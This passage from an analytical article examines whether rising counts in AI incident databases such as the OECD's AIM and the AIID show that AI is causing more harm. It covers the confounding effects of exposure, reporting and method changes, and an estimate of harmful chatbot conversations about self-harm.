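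Its definition of an incident also requires less. Mengesha and colleagues quote it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". The Qantas entry would be less misleading if AIM used the word "alleged". The foiled scam in Taiwan would count as a near harm under this definition.

The main drawback of human review is that it produces a smaller database. In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, compared with AIM's 9,218, and duplicates explain only part of the difference. Human review is slow and depends on a few people's interests and judgement. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. Agarwal and Nene also examined six entries in AIAAIC, another human-edited database, and concluded that three might not be incidents,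 depending on the definition. They judged that one of the three, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions, did not meet the OECD's definition.

Six entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits that would provide one. AIM could do this without giving up automation. If people checked 400 randomly chosen entries against the original articles, the OECD could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points.

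## Do rising counts show that AI is doing more harm?

AIM's monthly count has risen steeply, but that alone cannot show whether AI is doing more harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, reports an average of 92 entries a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025. Over the same years, many more people began to use AI and the press wrote much more about it. Either change could raise the count even if AI had become no more dangerous.

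Most of the paper is about how press attention moved between topics. The OECD sorts AIM's media reports into 14 thematic clusters, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each cluster's share of the coverage. Some shares rose, some fell and others fluctuated. The share for self-driving cars fell from nearly 18% of entries to under 8%.

The number of entries about self-driving cars may have risen even though their share fell by half, because other topics grew faster. If those percentages apply to 2022 and 2025, self-driving cars accounted for about 16 entries a month in 2022 and up to 26 in 2025.

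The OECD's summary of the paper is mostly careful to distinguish media coverage from actual harm. It describes some risks as gaining visibility relative to others and some themes as receiving "comparatively less coverage". But it also states that media reports offer insight into the "frequency" of AI-related harms, which is much harder to defend.

### Three things in one number

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three factors: how much people use AI (the exposure), how often that use causes harm, and how readily the harm gets reported. As a formula:

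entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

The table shows four ways the monthly count could rise from 92 entries to 322, which is almost exactly the OECD's figure for 2025. All the other numbers are invented.

| What changes | Uses a month | Harms per million uses | Harms a month | Share reported | Entries a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 920 million | 10 | 9,200 | 1% | 92 |
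| Reporting only | 920 million | 10 | 9,200 | 3.5% | 322 |
| Use only | 3,220 million | 10 | 32,200 | 1% | 322 |
| Danger only | 920 million | 35 | 32,200 | 1% | 322 |
| Ten times the use, safer AI | 9,200 million | 3.5 | 32,200 | 1% | 322 |

If reporting increases and nothing else changes, AI harms as many people as before, but the press covers more of them. In the last row, each use is about a third as dangerous as at the start, yet total harm has more than tripled. In that case, the answer to "Is AI doing more harm?" depends on whether the question is about total harm or the risk of each use.

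AI use has grown, but estimates of how much differ widely. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025, a little more than double. Mengesha and colleagues cite a sixfold rise in ChatGPT's weekly users, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. AIM's count has grown faster than the share of firms using AI but far more slowly than the number of ChatGPT users. The periods do not match exactly, but the choice of measure clearly affects the comparison more than that mismatch does.

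Reporting is harder to measure, and it can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AIID, which should also affect AIM because it too depends on the news. Public attention to AI tends to grow with its use, so reports can rise with use even if harm does not. But as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. For example, newspapers may stop covering lawyers who cite court cases invented by a chatbot, though the first such case was international news.

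### Do news counts follow real accidents?

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where this can be checked, because companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these records with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

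The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch, because shifting the series by up to six months produced a correlation of at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used the mileage records to convert the AIID's counts into incidents per million miles. This rate fell between December 2020 and November 2024, while the count stayed flat. They conclude that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. The evidence is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant.

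This was not a test of AIM, whose larger counts might track real events more closely. Counts between zero and four also vary by chance, and minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, appear in the state's records but rarely in newspapers. Even so, the news-based count showed almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell, although self-driving cars are among the most closely watched uses of AI.

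### Dividing by all AI news

To correct for growing press attention, the OECD lets visitors to AIM's front page view incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI-related events in the news. In its January 2026 talk, the OECD said this share had remained stable while the absolute number rose. By late October, the OECD was saying on the front page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

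This correction removes one source of distortion, the overall growth in AI coverage. If newspapers hire twice as many AI reporters and every AI topic gets twice as many stories, the count doubles but the share stays the same. A stable or falling share is also good evidence that the press has not become fixated on AI's harms.

The OECD divides the number of incidents by the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. Most AI news has nothing to do with harm, so the share of incidents can fall even as harm grows. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events a day and ten of them are incidents, a share of 1%. Two years later, harm has doubled and the press reports it as readily as before, so there are 20 incidents a day. Meanwhile, an investment boom has increased coverage of share prices, data centres and product launches, bringing the total to 3,000 events a day. The share has fallen to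 0.67%.

The share of incidents can also rise with no change in harm. If investors lose interest and the total drops from 1,000 events to 500 while incidents stay at ten, the share doubles.

The OECD's published averages are not enough to show how far the share of AI events that become AIM entries has fallen. The methodology page gives about 1,000 AI events and around ten entries a day, which is 1%. But in 2026, AIM's total grew by roughly 22 entries a day. If these were all new events, the share could have stayed below 1% only if the press was reporting more than 2,200 AI events a day. That is plausible in a boom, but the page still gives the old figure of about 1,000.

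### The break in November 2024

The OECD also changed its software between 2022 and 2025, so part of any difference between the counts for those two years may come from the change in method. The OECD is re-annotating the older entries, but its methodology page gives no completion date.

Re-annotation can remove old entries that were wrongly included, but it may not recover events the old software missed, because the OECD describes it as covering incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. For example, suppose the current method would accept 100 events from a month in 2022, but the old classifier found only 90 of them and wrongly flagged 60 others. Re-annotation would remove the 60 and leave 90 entries. If a month in 2025 also had 100 such events and the new software found them all, the chart would show an 11% rise even though the number of events was the same.

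An error of that size would explain very little of a 250% rise. Adding languages could explain more, since the old classifier received English text. Unless the OECD has also gone back and added Korean news from 2022, some of the increase comes from wider coverage, though nobody outside the project can tell how much.

In 2026, AIM grew by 22 entries a day, or about 660 a month, twice the average for 2025. Some of that growth may not reflect new events, because the OECD changed the classes its models use during the year and may still have been reprocessing the archive. The number for a past year can also change, so anyone comparing years should at least take all the figures from AIM on the same day.

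### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a different approach: choose one narrow kind of harm, estimate the harm and the exposure separately, and compare how fast each has grown. Their estimate of about 4 million harmful chatbot conversations in the United States in 2025 comes from their main example, suicide and self-harm. They made it in three steps, and did the same for 2024:

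1. **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American, they estimated that about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** They assumed that OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, 0.15% of users a week, held for all chatbots.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

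| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

Total harm rose, but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. AIM's matching entries rose almost tenfold, which would have given a very different impression.

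The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The estimated fall in risk depends on the improvement that OpenAI reported from August 2025. Without that improvement, 60% of the 12 million conversations, or 7.2 million, would have gone badly, and the risk would not have fallen. The 0.15% hardly affects the trend in risk, because it applies equally to both years and cancels out. OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary use may have been much lower in both years.

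Using OpenAI's figures for the whole market is another weakness. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, and by May 2026 Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. But the direction of the result is fairly robust to this problem. If 40% of the conversations in 2025 took place on other chatbots, and those chatbots did not improve at all, the total would be about 5.3 million harmful conversations, or 44%, still well below 60%.

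An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to "character" chatbots designed to agree with them. Character AI, the largest such platform, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

The researchers label the overall result "Mitigating", their class for harms where exposure is growing but each exposure has become less harmful. They give this label a weight of only 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating", where the risk per conversation rises too. These weights come from a simulation in which each harm estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The factors are themselves rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little.

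The approach is also hard to extend. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because nobody knows how many attacks criminals attempt. No one could correct AIM's whole count this way, since no single measure of exposure covers car crashes, chatbots and job cuts.

### Does a steady bias cancel out?

A database that misses 99% of harms can still measure a trend if it misses 99% every year. If harms double from 10,000 to 20,000, the entries double from 100 to 200. Mengesha and colleagues argue for comparing trends instead of absolute numbers for this reason, but only if the measurement protocol stays fixed, which AIM's did not between 2022 and 2025.

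For rising counts to show that AI is doing more harm, the bias in news coverage must also stay the same over time. That is unlikely, because interest in AI surged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Even if the press reports a constant share of each kind of harm, the total count can mislead when the mix of harms changes. Suppose newspapers report 80% of self-driving crashes and 0.1% of unfair credit refusals. In the first year, 100 crashes and 10,000 refusals lead to 80 entries for crashes and 10 for refusals. In a later year, 50 crashes and 20,000 refusals lead to 40 entries for crashes and 20 for refusals. The count falls from 90 to 60, while the number of harms almost doubles from 10,100 to 20,050.

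The defence works best for a single kind of harm over a short period when neither the software nor press interest changed much.

### How others use the counts

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites both AIM and the AIID. It says the number of reported AI incidents has "continued to increase significantly", and that AIM's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The report warns that the AIID is skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents. However, its list of highlights gives the AIID's rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 without mentioning that the use of AI also grew. The only caution there is the word "documented", which is easy to miss. The trade publication AI News repeated both the AIID's figures and AIM's January peak.

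That peak is also a poor measure of the scale of harm. Around the same time, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise pictures of real women and minors. TIME reported an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, or 435 in about four minutes.

Abraham and colleagues describe how quickly a claim based on incident reports can gain authority. A post on the AIID's blog said that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented this as the finding of a study.

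*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is more careful. It analyses 1,331 incidents from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC that involved children, and warns that it counts only reported incidents, that one product can generate many of them, and that the databases may record related events separately. It also warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. AIM's count might therefore barely rise even if such harms grew quickly.
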